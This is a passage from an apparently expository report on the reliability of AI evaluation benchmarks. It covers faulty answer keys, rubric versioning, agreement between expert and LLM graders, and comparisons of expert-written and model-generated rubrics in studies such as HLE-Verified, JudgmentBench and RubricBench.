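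Contributors, who competed for prize money, first had to submit a question that leading AI models got wrong. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this test and went to human reviewers. In the first round, reviewers with graduate-level training gave feedback, and contributors used it to improve their questions. In the second round, the organisers and further experts chose which questions to accept. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. After release, the organisers offered rewards for reported errors and had university students work through a sample.

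The first step, which keeps only the questions that models fail, raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, of which 500 have a wrong key. A good model will "fail" nearly all of these, say 475, because its correct answer doesn't match the key. If models also fail 15% of the 9,500 sound questions, 1,425 of those remain. The share of questions with a wrong key has risen from 5% to 25% (475 of 1,900) before any expert has read them. Builders of rubric benchmarks cause the same problem if they drop the criteria that every system meets.

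In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the requirement that models fail each question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also mentions that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

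The result is closer than it looks to that of the organisers' own check, described earlier, which found an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one expert's objection is enough to count as an error. Much of the gap therefore comes from the rule for counting errors. The rest may come from the different samples, or from asking experts rather than searching for contradicting papers. A paper that contradicts an answer can be wrong or out of date, and experts working from memory can miss a paper.

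*Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026, according to the University of Sydney (2026). A month later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented a corrected version of the full set. Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the supporting reasoning separately. Leading models tried each question eight times to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key, and internal experts made the final decision. For repairable questions, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them without changing what the question was meant to test.

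| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and verified | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The three quarters of questions counted in these figures were not all wrong. "Uncertain" often means that the team lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, particularly in engineering and the humanities. Many of the revised questions had faults only in the supporting reasoning, which doesn't affect scores. The share with faults that did affect scores can be estimated from the models' results on text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 percentage points on those whose problem or answer had changed and 7.8 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the total (7.8 ÷ 29.9). Most of the other models' results give nearly the same share.

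Most faults in the answers were plain errors, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Some corrections are debatable, though. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. It asks what the acceptance rate should be if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because real hardware introduces small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, so it would have been safer to state in the question that it was about the theory.

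The corrected scores may also be slightly too favourable to AI systems, because models' answers influenced which questions were reviewed and some of the corrections came from models. Experts made the final decisions, but seeing a correction that several models agree on can bias them towards accepting it, as any draft can.

### Finding errors and measuring them

Questions that a model confidently gets wrong are a good place to look for errors. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised text-only questions after the corrections, because much of its apparent overconfidence had come from faulty questions.

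*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, relied on this method. Its builders reviewed the questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. This finds many errors with little work, but measuring the overall error rate would require a random sample, and the builders acknowledge that they haven't measured it. The method can also favour the system that supplied the failures, because it corrects errors that lowered that system's score but may miss errors that lowered only its competitors' scores. Reviewing the confident failures of several systems would reduce this advantage.

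The same approach would work for rubrics. A builder could look for criteria that otherwise excellent answers keep missing and have an expert decide whether the answers or the criterion is at fault. Checking a random sample of criteria from every rubric would then give an estimate of how many faults remain.

### Changing a published rubric

Once a benchmark is public, every correction creates a new version, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. Zhai and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 at 33.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 24.9% on the original text-only questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, and at 43.3% and 36.4% on the corrected version. GPT-5.2 clearly leads on both versions, but a table that listed its original score beside DeepSeek's corrected one would put DeepSeek three points ahead.

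So when a rubric changes, the builders have to grade every earlier answer again under the new text. How much work this takes depends on the change:

| Change | Work needed |
|---|---|
| A weight | Recalculate all scores for that prompt from the stored verdicts |
| A deleted criterion | Remove its verdicts and recalculate |
| A new or reworded criterion | Grade every stored answer on that criterion and recalculate |
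| The judge model or its instructions | Grade every stored answer on every criterion |
| The prompt or its files | Have every system answer again, then grade the new answers |

Even a small deletion affects the scoring of all answers, because it changes the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the builders delete the +2 criterion about the company's other loans. The answer that only warned of the breach and recommended contacting the bank still has 18 points, but out of 28 instead of 30, so its score rises from 0.60 to 0.64 even though its verdicts are unchanged. The answer that mentioned the other loans loses 2 points, and its score falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

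After rewording one criterion, the builders can regrade it alone only if the judge grades each criterion separately. Peng and colleagues found that in long coding tasks, every judge they tested became less accurate when given four or five criteria together. If the judge grades the whole rubric at once, changing one criterion may affect its verdicts on the others, so the builders should regrade the full rubric.

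Corrections are easiest to make before the first official run. *AGIBenchmark* checks its tasks with a pilot model that isn't part of the comparison, then freezes tasks and scoring. The freeze also prevents its developers from adjusting the standard after seeing which system is winning. Later corrections would require the stored answers, the verdicts, the exact text of each version and the name of the judge model. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* asks users to report that name with every score. If the prompt has changed and a company has since withdrawn the system that wrote the stored answers, those answers don't help, and the system's score stays with the old version.

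## Agreement between experts, and whether rubric scores track quality

Even a rubric with no obvious faults produces useful scores only if experts accept the criteria, graders apply them in much the same way, and better answers earn higher totals. A rubric can meet one of these conditions and fail another, and most benchmark papers report figures for only one or two.

### Accepting a criterion and thinking of it

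PRBench's closing vote measured whether experts accepted the criteria, and they agreed with 93.9% of them. Akyürek and colleagues didn't mention weights in their definition of agreement, so an expert could agree with a criterion and still think it deserved half the points.

Accepting a colleague's criterion is much easier than thinking of it. Suppose two tax lawyers each write 16 equally weighted criteria for the same prompt, and eight of them coincide. If they then vote on each other's lists, they may approve every criterion, for 100% agreement, because the eight that each hadn't thought of are sensible too. But an answer that meets all of the first lawyer's criteria, and only the eight shared ones on the second lawyer's list, scores 1.00 under the first rubric and 0.50 under the second.

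A stronger test would have the second expert write a rubric from the prompt alone, grade the same answers with both rubrics, and compare the scores. RubricBench's two separately written versions would allow this comparison. Writing a rubric takes much longer than approving one, but the test would show how much a score depends on who wrote the criteria.

The vote also has no baseline for how often experts accept bad criteria. A careless expert who always clicks "agree" produces a higher acceptance rate than a careful one, although PRBench makes this less likely by requiring a short written reason. Benchmark builders could measure how careful voters are by planting criteria they know to be wrong, such as one that cites a repealed statute. An acceptance rate of 93.9% would be strong evidence that the real criteria are sound if voters rejected 19 of 20 planted ones, but weak evidence if they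 rejected only five.

### Two experts grading the same answer

Akyürek and colleagues also tested how similarly experts apply the criteria. For 101 tasks, two experts and three LLM judges graded the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, marking each criterion as met or not met.

| Grader | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, compared with the other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1, average over both experts | 0.605 | 0.802 |
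| o4-mini, average over both experts | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, average over both experts | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The two best judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Their agreement was slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so the small differences shouldn't be read as a ranking. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the benchmark's judge because it was cheaper.

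The experts agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.589), much like experts who label faults in rubrics. If the two experts marked criteria as met at about the same rate, they disagreed on at most about 21% of the verdicts. That upper limit is more than three times the share of criteria that experts rejected in the closing vote. People who accept a criterion as written can still disagree about whether a particular paragraph meets it.

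A benchmark average can be stable even when experts disagree about the scores of single answers. PRBench rubrics average 17.6 criteria, so at a disagreement rate of 21%, two experts disagree on between three and four of them. If the weights are equal and the disagreements are random in direction, the experts' scores for a single answer will typically differ by about 11 points out of 100. Averaged over the 500 legal tasks, this difference shrinks to about half a point. But averaging doesn't remove the difference if one expert is consistently stricter than the other.

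In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The judges matched the human annotators better with two verdicts (macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76) than with three (about 0.53 to 0.57). Part of that gap comes from the extra option, which makes agreement by chance less likely. Rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the ranges are roughly 0.43 to 0.52 with two verdicts and 0.29 to 0.35 with three. A smaller gap remains, so the judges do seem to have trouble with partial credit. The two-verdict scores also hide any disagreement between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", because they count both as "not satisfied".

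Sharma and colleagues report that the judges' agreement was 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement, which implies a human figure of about 0.88, compared with 0.813 for PRBench's experts. Nagl cites work in which experts agreed almost perfectly on yes-or-no criteria. Agreement evidently varies widely with the field, the wording of the criteria and the answers, so builders can't assume that a figure from another benchmark applies to their own.

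### Comparing a judge with a majority

Legal Research Bench has 413 questions on US law, with yes-or-no criteria that attorneys wrote and reviewed. Three attorneys graded 341 of these items. According to Nagl, LLM judges from three providers agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. These figures don't show that the judges are more reliable than the attorneys because, as Nagl points out, the comparison isn't like for like.

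A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so a rater will usually agree with it more often than with a single person. Suppose half of the items are truly met, and each attorney gives the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two attorneys then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, for a kappa of 0.64, the same as the published figure. The majority of three attorneys is right 97.2% of the time. A fourth attorney with the same accuracy would agree with that majority at a kappa of about 0.76, higher than any judge's.

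The attorneys might instead agree on all the clear items and split at random on the contested ones. A majority vote would then predict a fourth attorney's verdict no better than a single attorney's vote does, and the figure would stay at 0.64. The judges' 0.71 to 0.73 lies between these two extremes, so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the judges or the attorneys are more reliable.

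In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Nagl reports that a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. Comparing a judge with that average would therefore use a much more reliable standard than comparing one professor with another.

PRBench avoids the problem by comparing each judge with one expert at a time. Another solution is the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one annotator and checks whether the judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does. A judge for Swiss law exams passed this test against three experts, but the standard was not high because the experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only 0.49.

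### What a rubric adds

In the German mock exam in public law described earlier, the spread of grades was 44% smaller with a marking scheme (2.94 points instead of 5.25), though some of the reduction may come from differences between the two groups of graders. Language models mostly came closer to the human grades on that exam when they had the scheme, but their grades also fell within a narrower range. A grader that gives everyone a middling mark rarely makes a large error, so a small average deviation doesn't prove that the model can tell strong scripts from weak ones.

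Other studies that Nagl reviews measured how well models rank or classify exam scripts. On German law exams, giving GPT-5 a sample solution and the grading scheme raised its weighted kappa with the human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The scheme contributed more than the sample solution. However, the same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the graders, and the experiment used only 87 scripts. On four final exams at US law schools, the correlation between GPT-5's grades and the professor's was 0.78 to 0.93 when the model had the professor's rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a bare prompt.

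*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain from grading with a rubric. In each of its 25 tasks, an AI agent builds a complete financial model, such as a valuation or a merger analysis, in a spreadsheet. A finance professional wrote a rubric for each type of financial model, with 5 to 11 categories and up to 140 scoring criteria. People graded the work on ten of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same work with and without the rubric. The correlation between Claude's scores and the human scores was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it.

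This comparison probably flatters the rubric, for several reasons:

- The human graders used the same rubric. A judge that follows it will come closer to their scores even if the rubric rewards the wrong things.
- Someone without financial expertise wrote the alternative, a short guide to scoring from 0 to 100. A short guide by a banker might have done better.
- The judge went through the rubric category by category but gave a single overall score without it, so the procedure changed along with the criteria.

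The sample is also small. Even if the correlations are based on 30 pieces of work (one by a person and two by AI agents for each task), the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about −0.17 to 0.53 without the rubric and 0.34 to 0.81 with it. The rubric probably improves the correlation, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Krumdick and colleagues report much higher agreement among human graders, whose scores correlated at 0.986 with one another and 0.965 with the lead expert's. These figures aren't comparable with PRBench's kappa, since total scores can match even when graders disagree on individual criteria. A finance analyst also guided the graders and verified their scorecards, which probably made the scores more alike.

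### The right order at the wrong level

A correlation shows whether a judge ranks answers correctly, but not whether the scores are right. If a judge gives every exam three points too many, the correlation is perfect, but some candidates who should have failed will pass.

In FrontierFinance, the judge overrated the AI agents even with the rubric. Trained data annotators gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8% on ten tasks, while the judge gave them 87.5% and 83.0% on the full set of 25. A finance expert scored financial models that professionals had built for the same ten tasks, and these averaged 77.2%. GPT-5.4 was therefore about six points behind the professionals when people graded its work, but about ten points ahead on the judge's scores. The comparison between the human scores is rough, because different people graded the agents and the professionals. The difference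 in tasks may explain some of the judge's higher scores, but Krumdick and colleagues found that the judge consistently overestimated the agents' work on the tasks that people had graded.

In a more extreme example from Poland, three AI-written judgments for the exam that qualifies members of the public-procurement appeals board failed with 8 to 37 points out of 100, because the examining committee found fundamental errors in them. An LLM judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same texts 85 to 90 points. As Nagl notes, a list of criteria doesn't catch every fundamental error. An answer can cover the expected points and still contain one mistake that makes it useless.

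The human scores in FrontierFinance roughly reflect usefulness. Graders judged that one of the ten financial models built by professionals would need rebuilding from scratch, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. The three rank in the same order by average rubric score. But the same person scored each model and judged whether it needed rebuilding, with the rubric in front of them, so the two measures aren't independent.

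### JudgmentBench

Testing whether rubric scores reflect quality requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the rubric. Such a measure is hard to find in law. The winning side's brief isn't necessarily better written, since the facts or the judge may have decided the case. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (May 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore generated answers at three intended levels of quality and tested whether lawyers' assessments matched that order.

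The team, from Stanford University, Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, took 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 on business transactions and 14 on litigation. In one, a company's general counsel needs a memo on how a merger affects employees' share awards. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task and other experts had reviewed it, which are the first two stages of a rubric pipeline.

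Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its instructions set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". It wrote 50 versions per task and level so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually strong or weak text. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience had compared several ways of varying quality and found this one realistic. As a further check, GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer over the intermediate one in 67. Other methods produced clearer differences, with agreement of up to 90%, but Yang and colleagues wanted a task that was not too easy.

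Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, choosing the better answer each time with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

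Yang and colleagues then worked out how each method ranked the levels for each task. For the rubrics, they averaged the scores at each level. For the pairs, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength *s* such that level A beats level B with probability *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). They chose the strengths that best fit the observed choices. They then compared each ranking with the intended one by rank correlation, which for three levels is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order.

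| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

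Rubric scores barely recovered the order, even though scoring took more than twice as long as choosing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rank correlation is 0.494 to 1.021, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference between 0.908 and 0.150 is much larger than the difference between individual assessments. A lawyer choosing between two answers picked the one from the lower level a third of the time. But each of the 90 combinations of task and pair of levels averaged 17 choices. If each choice is right with probability 0.669 and the mistakes are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, close to what Yang and colleagues found. Pairwise choice works well when many lawyers assess the same levels. A company that asks one lawyer to compare two memos should expect the choice to be right closer to 67% of the time.

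The rubrics' problem was apparently that most criteria didn't distinguish between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate answers on each positive criterion, the two answers received the same points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answer received more in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The rubric scores were spread widely rather than bunched at the top of the scale. Removing the negative criteria made little difference to the lawyers' results.

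Most of the criteria seemed relevant. In five rubrics the team analysed, 67 of the 84 criteria corresponded to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. But an excellent and an intermediate memo may both earn the same points for mentioning the employees' unvested shares, even though only the excellent one explains the consequences well. An expert voting on each criterion separately would probably accept it.

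The lawyers were also only moderately consistent in applying the rubrics, with a reliability of 0.442 when several of them scored the same answer. Yang and colleagues could not calculate a comparable figure for the pairwise choices, because different lawyers saw the same pair only three times.

In the current version of the paper, the recorded assessment time is about 242 hours, with an estimated value of $48,500. The estimate assumes $1,000 an hour for lawyers at the partner firms and $125 for those recruited by Snorkel AI, which implies that the partner firms supplied only about 21 of the hours. The partner firms' lawyers worked for free, so the estimate is not the study's actual cost.

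### LLM judges on the same answers

All eight LLM judges showed the same pattern, favouring the higher-level answer more often in pairwise comparisons than in rubric scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured it in 89.0% of pairwise comparisons but only 46.5% of comparisons between its rubric scores. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%, so its rubric scores ranked the weaker answer higher more than half the time.

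Penalties explain most of GPT-5.4's poor result. It awarded better answers more positive points on average (9.4 for intermediate, 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent) but also deducted more from them (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The net scores are 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which puts the excellent answers last. It was instructed to count every instance of a fault, and a longer answer has more room for faults. Without the deductions, it scored excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of the tasks instead of 37%. Builders who use negative criteria could avoid this problem by capping the deduction for each fault, or by deducting for each fault only once, as PRBench does.

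### The effect of length

The higher-level answers were also longer, so a lawyer who simply preferred longer answers would have appeared to judge quality well. The median excellent answer had about twice as many words as the intermediate answer to the same task, and the longer answer was the higher-level one in 99.3% of the pairs.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a second experiment. They kept the excellent answers but had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs, having already judged the original versions. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

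A simple model divides the original advantage into a part connected with length (*L*) and a remainder (*Q*), and assumes that reversing the lengths only changes the sign of *L*:

before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0 percentage points. About two thirds of the original advantage over chance is therefore associated with length. At equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time. The 95% interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so it barely excludes zero.

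This 57% can't be compared directly with the rubrics' 54.2% to judge whether pairwise choice has an advantage, because Yang and colleagues did not repeat the rubric scoring with the longer weak answers, and length can raise rubric scores too. In ResearchRubrics, scores correlated with length at about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's reports. Extra length can also be useful, since a longer memo may cover exceptions that a client needs to know about. The rewritten answers may have been better than the originals, in which case preferring them was partly correct. The experiment shows that 0.908 overstates how well lawyers recognised quality apart from length, but not by how much.

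### Objections to the comparison

Nagl, who favours rubric-based grading, objects that JudgmentBench's quality levels came from prompting, which raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real memo may be thorough but unclear, or well argued but missing an important issue. Rubrics are good at catching missed issues, so Nagl argues that JudgmentBench lacks the kind of difference they measure best.

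Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by using answers whose six qualities were set to different levels. On 1,500 pairs, GPT-5.4 favoured the answer with the higher average level in 58% of pairwise comparisons and 45% of rubric comparisons. This gap was about the same as the one for neighbouring levels in the original answers. However, no lawyers assessed these mixed answers, and a prompt still determined which answer counted as better.

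The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-level answer in only 55.7% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for the three lawyers with three years or less. Both groups were small, but the difference raises another doubt about the levels. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, or less impressed by long memos. If they were less impressed by length, the intended order is a questionable standard, and a method that recovered it perfectly would not necessarily be better.

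Nagl also objects that nobody had tested the rubrics on graded answers before the study. A round of trial grading might have revealed that answers of different quality earned the same points on most criteria. The rubrics are also fairly short, with a median of 12 criteria, compared with 17 for PRBench's legal tasks, and three of them have only two or three. With so few criteria, it is hard to separate three levels of quality. The result is strong evidence against these rubrics, and a warning that review by a second lawyer doesn't ensure that a rubric separates good work from mediocre work. It is weaker evidence against longer rubrics that builders have tested on real answers.

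A ranking also comes without reasons. If a lawyer prefers memo A to memo B, the developer of the system that wrote memo B doesn't learn whether the memo missed a deadline or merely read less well. The preference doesn't show whether either memo is good enough to send to a client, and a memo's rank can change when others are added. Nagl sees a conflict between ranking exams and the examiner's legal duty to justify a grade. Yang and colleagues accept much of this and suggest that rubrics may remain useful for diagnosis or as a guide for people comparing answers. But on the US law exams mentioned earlier, GPT-5 did no better when it used the rubric to compare pairs of answers than when it used the rubric to grade them.

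The time advantage also depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, so both methods needed three evaluations per task. Twenty answers make 190 pairs. At the median times in JudgmentBench, comparing every pair once would take about six hours per task, while scoring each answer once would take a little over an hour and a half. Comparing every pair is quicker only when there are five answers or fewer. With more, builders would have to compare some of the pairs and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rest.

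Builders can also use pairwise choices to test a rubric before they publish it. They could ask several experts who haven't seen the rubric to choose between two real answers of similar length and explain their choice, then check whether the rubric gives the preferred answer the higher score. Seventeen choices on one pair would take about half an hour of expert time in total. Where the scores and the choices disagree, the experts' reasons would show whether the rubric lacks a criterion or the experts were swayed by style.

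## Expert rubrics compared with generated and hybrid rubrics

Pairwise choices can also show how much it matters who wrote a rubric. *RubricBench*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. A judge model checks both answers against a rubric and picks a winner. If the same judge picks the preferred answer more often with a human-written rubric than with one it wrote itself, the difference must come from the criteria.

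### The gap on hard pairs

The builders, from the Chinese technology company Tencent and several universities, took pairs of answers from existing collections and kept only the difficult ones. Some pairs have prompts with several requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse answer looks better, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long as the other or reaches a plausible conclusion through faulty reasoning. Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students, wrote the rubrics from the prompts without seeing the answers. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

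The table shows how often each judge picked the preferred answer.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

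Without a rubric, the judges averaged 50%, the same as guessing. They averaged 56% with their own rubrics and 83% with the human ones. The gap between the two kinds of rubric is 22 to 28 points depending on the judge, and it is only slightly smaller for Gemini-3-Pro than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

The gap also appears when people do the grading, so poor grading by the models doesn't explain it. On a random sample of 100 pairs, human graders picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini-written ones. Gemini picked it 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. Accuracy therefore depended more on the rubric (a difference of about 30 points) than on the grader (7 to 9 points).

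More computation did not help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of samples of generated criteria rose from four to 32, and asking models to refine their rubrics made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 58.0% with its own rubrics to 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria, about two thirds of the gain from using eight human criteria (85.3%).

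The size of the gap depends on the task. Replacing rubrics generated by one method with human rubrics raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 74.2% to 85.5% on instruction-following tasks and from 25.3% to 91.3% on safety tasks. One safety prompt asks for explicit content about a real person. The human rubric rewards a refusal, while the generated one checks whether the answer contains the requested details. Models can turn stated requirements into criteria fairly well, but they are bad at recognising when a good answer should not do what the prompt asks. Safety makes up only 7% of the pairs, so it accounts for less than five points of the overall gap.

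Another prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to say that the rate is missing, ask for it and avoid calculating with a guess. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate. The human rubric is defensible, but some advisers would prefer an answer that states an assumed rate and gives a provisional figure. PRBench counts stating assumptions as a good way to handle uncertainty.

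Two features of the design probably widen the gap. The builders looked for pairs that mislead judges, so generated rubrics would presumably do better on ordinary pairs. The human rubrics also went through two annotators and a senior reviewer, and the team spot-checked the results against model answers, while the generated rubrics went to the judge without review. The comparison is strong evidence against using a model's first draft, but it doesn't show how good a generated rubric can become after research and checking.

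### A model rewrites expert criteria

Sharma and colleagues had a model expand each finished expert criterion in ResearchRubrics into a single sentence of about 100 words. The model had to keep the original content, clarify vague terms, and add examples and any missing information. With the expanded criteria, agreement between the LLM judge and human annotators, measured as macro F1, fell sharply.

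| Reports by | Two verdicts, original → expanded | Three verdicts, original → expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.724 → 0.508 | 0.559 → 0.371 |
| Google | 0.760 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.417 |
| OpenAI | 0.721 → 0.528 | 0.557 → 0.387 |

Agreement drops by 15 to 22 points, to close to the level of random guessing, which is about 0.50 with two possible verdicts and 0.33 with three.

The instructions to the model help to explain why. The model might expand a criterion that requires advice to contact the bank before 31 December so that it also requires a draft waiver request, a list of documents and a fallback plan. An answer that met the original criterion could then fail the expanded one. As in the test of examples, the annotators had probably judged the reports only against the original criteria. If so, the two sides applied different standards, and some disagreement was inevitable.

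Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert curation. Their experiment supports leaving concise criteria alone, but it is only weak evidence about generated rubrics because the model rewrote existing criteria rather than writing a rubric from scratch.

### Clinicians and a model on 823 cases

The most favourable evidence on cost comes from medicine. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) studied Hyperscribe, a system that turns recordings of medical appointments into updates to patients' charts. The study used 823 cases, 736 from real appointments and 87 invented.

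Two clinicians worked independently on each case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the system, and chose the best and the worst. Each then wrote a rubric, starting from either a blank page or a pre-filled draft. A rubric was accepted only if the best note's lowest score across three scoring runs was higher than the worst note's highest.

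About half of the rubrics passed this test (3,060 of 5,797), and the study used 1,646 of them, two per case. Evidently, clinicians who know which note is better often fail to write criteria that lead a model to the same choice. One reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference" between similar notes.

OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric per case from the same transcript, history and existing note. Its rubrics did not have to pass the test. Both kinds of rubric were short, with a median of five criteria for the clinicians and four to six for the model.

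| | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per accepted rubric | 17.7 minutes | – |
| Cost per rubric | About $29.50 | About $0.02 |
| Tested on notes of known order | Yes | No |

The clinicians' figure is based on 919 hours of work at $100 an hour and 3,108 accepted rubrics, slightly more than the 3,060 given elsewhere in the paper. Dividing the same hours among the 1,646 rubrics the study used gives about 33 minutes and $56 per rubric. The hours include reading the case and comparing notes, so the higher price also covers testing that the two-cent rubric did not receive.

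Shah and colleagues then scored ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe and compared how the rubrics ranked the notes. Ten notes make 45 pairs. Without ties, Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rubrics order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by 45. A tau of 0.42 means that the rubrics agree on about 32 pairs and disagree on 13.

| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Tau, two clinicians | Tau, clinician and model |
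|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer language models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Cheaper mix of models | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other than with the model's. For the last three, they agreed with the model's at least as much as with each other. About two thirds of this change came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other, and the other third from the model's rubrics agreeing more with theirs.

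Shah and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that as the notes improved, more of them scored near 100%, leaving small differences that are hard to rank. The second is that the generated rubrics improved. This is doubtful, because they describe only one set of 823 generated rubrics, and a fixed rubric can't improve between versions. A more likely explanation is that the notes changed. The clinicians had written their criteria after seeing particular notes, so some criteria may have targeted faults that later versions no longer had.

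The task also suits a model because Shah and colleagues assessed whether notes faithfully recorded the appointment, not whether the clinical decisions were good. The transcript and chart contained nearly everything the model needed. A model asked to judge a choice of treatment would have to supply more of the standard itself. Every rubric, whoever wrote it, also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition. With only about five criteria per rubric, these shared criteria probably raised agreement.

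### Models that research and audit their rubrics

*DoGBench*, released in September 2026, uses models to write rubrics for changes to software documentation. A research agent reads the code, searches the web and can run the software to see what a reader would experience. Models turn its findings into criteria and compare several candidate answers to look for gaps. The debate with the auditing model described earlier then removes any criterion that can't be supported with specific evidence, such as a test or a line of code.

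The builders compared the generated rubrics with criteria from the software projects' maintainers. For 23 documentation tasks, a maintainer commented on anonymous candidate answers without seeing the generated rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the comments into criteria, which the maintainer edited and approved. These "human" rubrics are therefore also hybrids, although their content began with an expert's comments.

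| | Maintainers' criteria found in generated rubrics | Generated criteria found in maintainers' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 220 (90.9%) | 216 (59.8%) |
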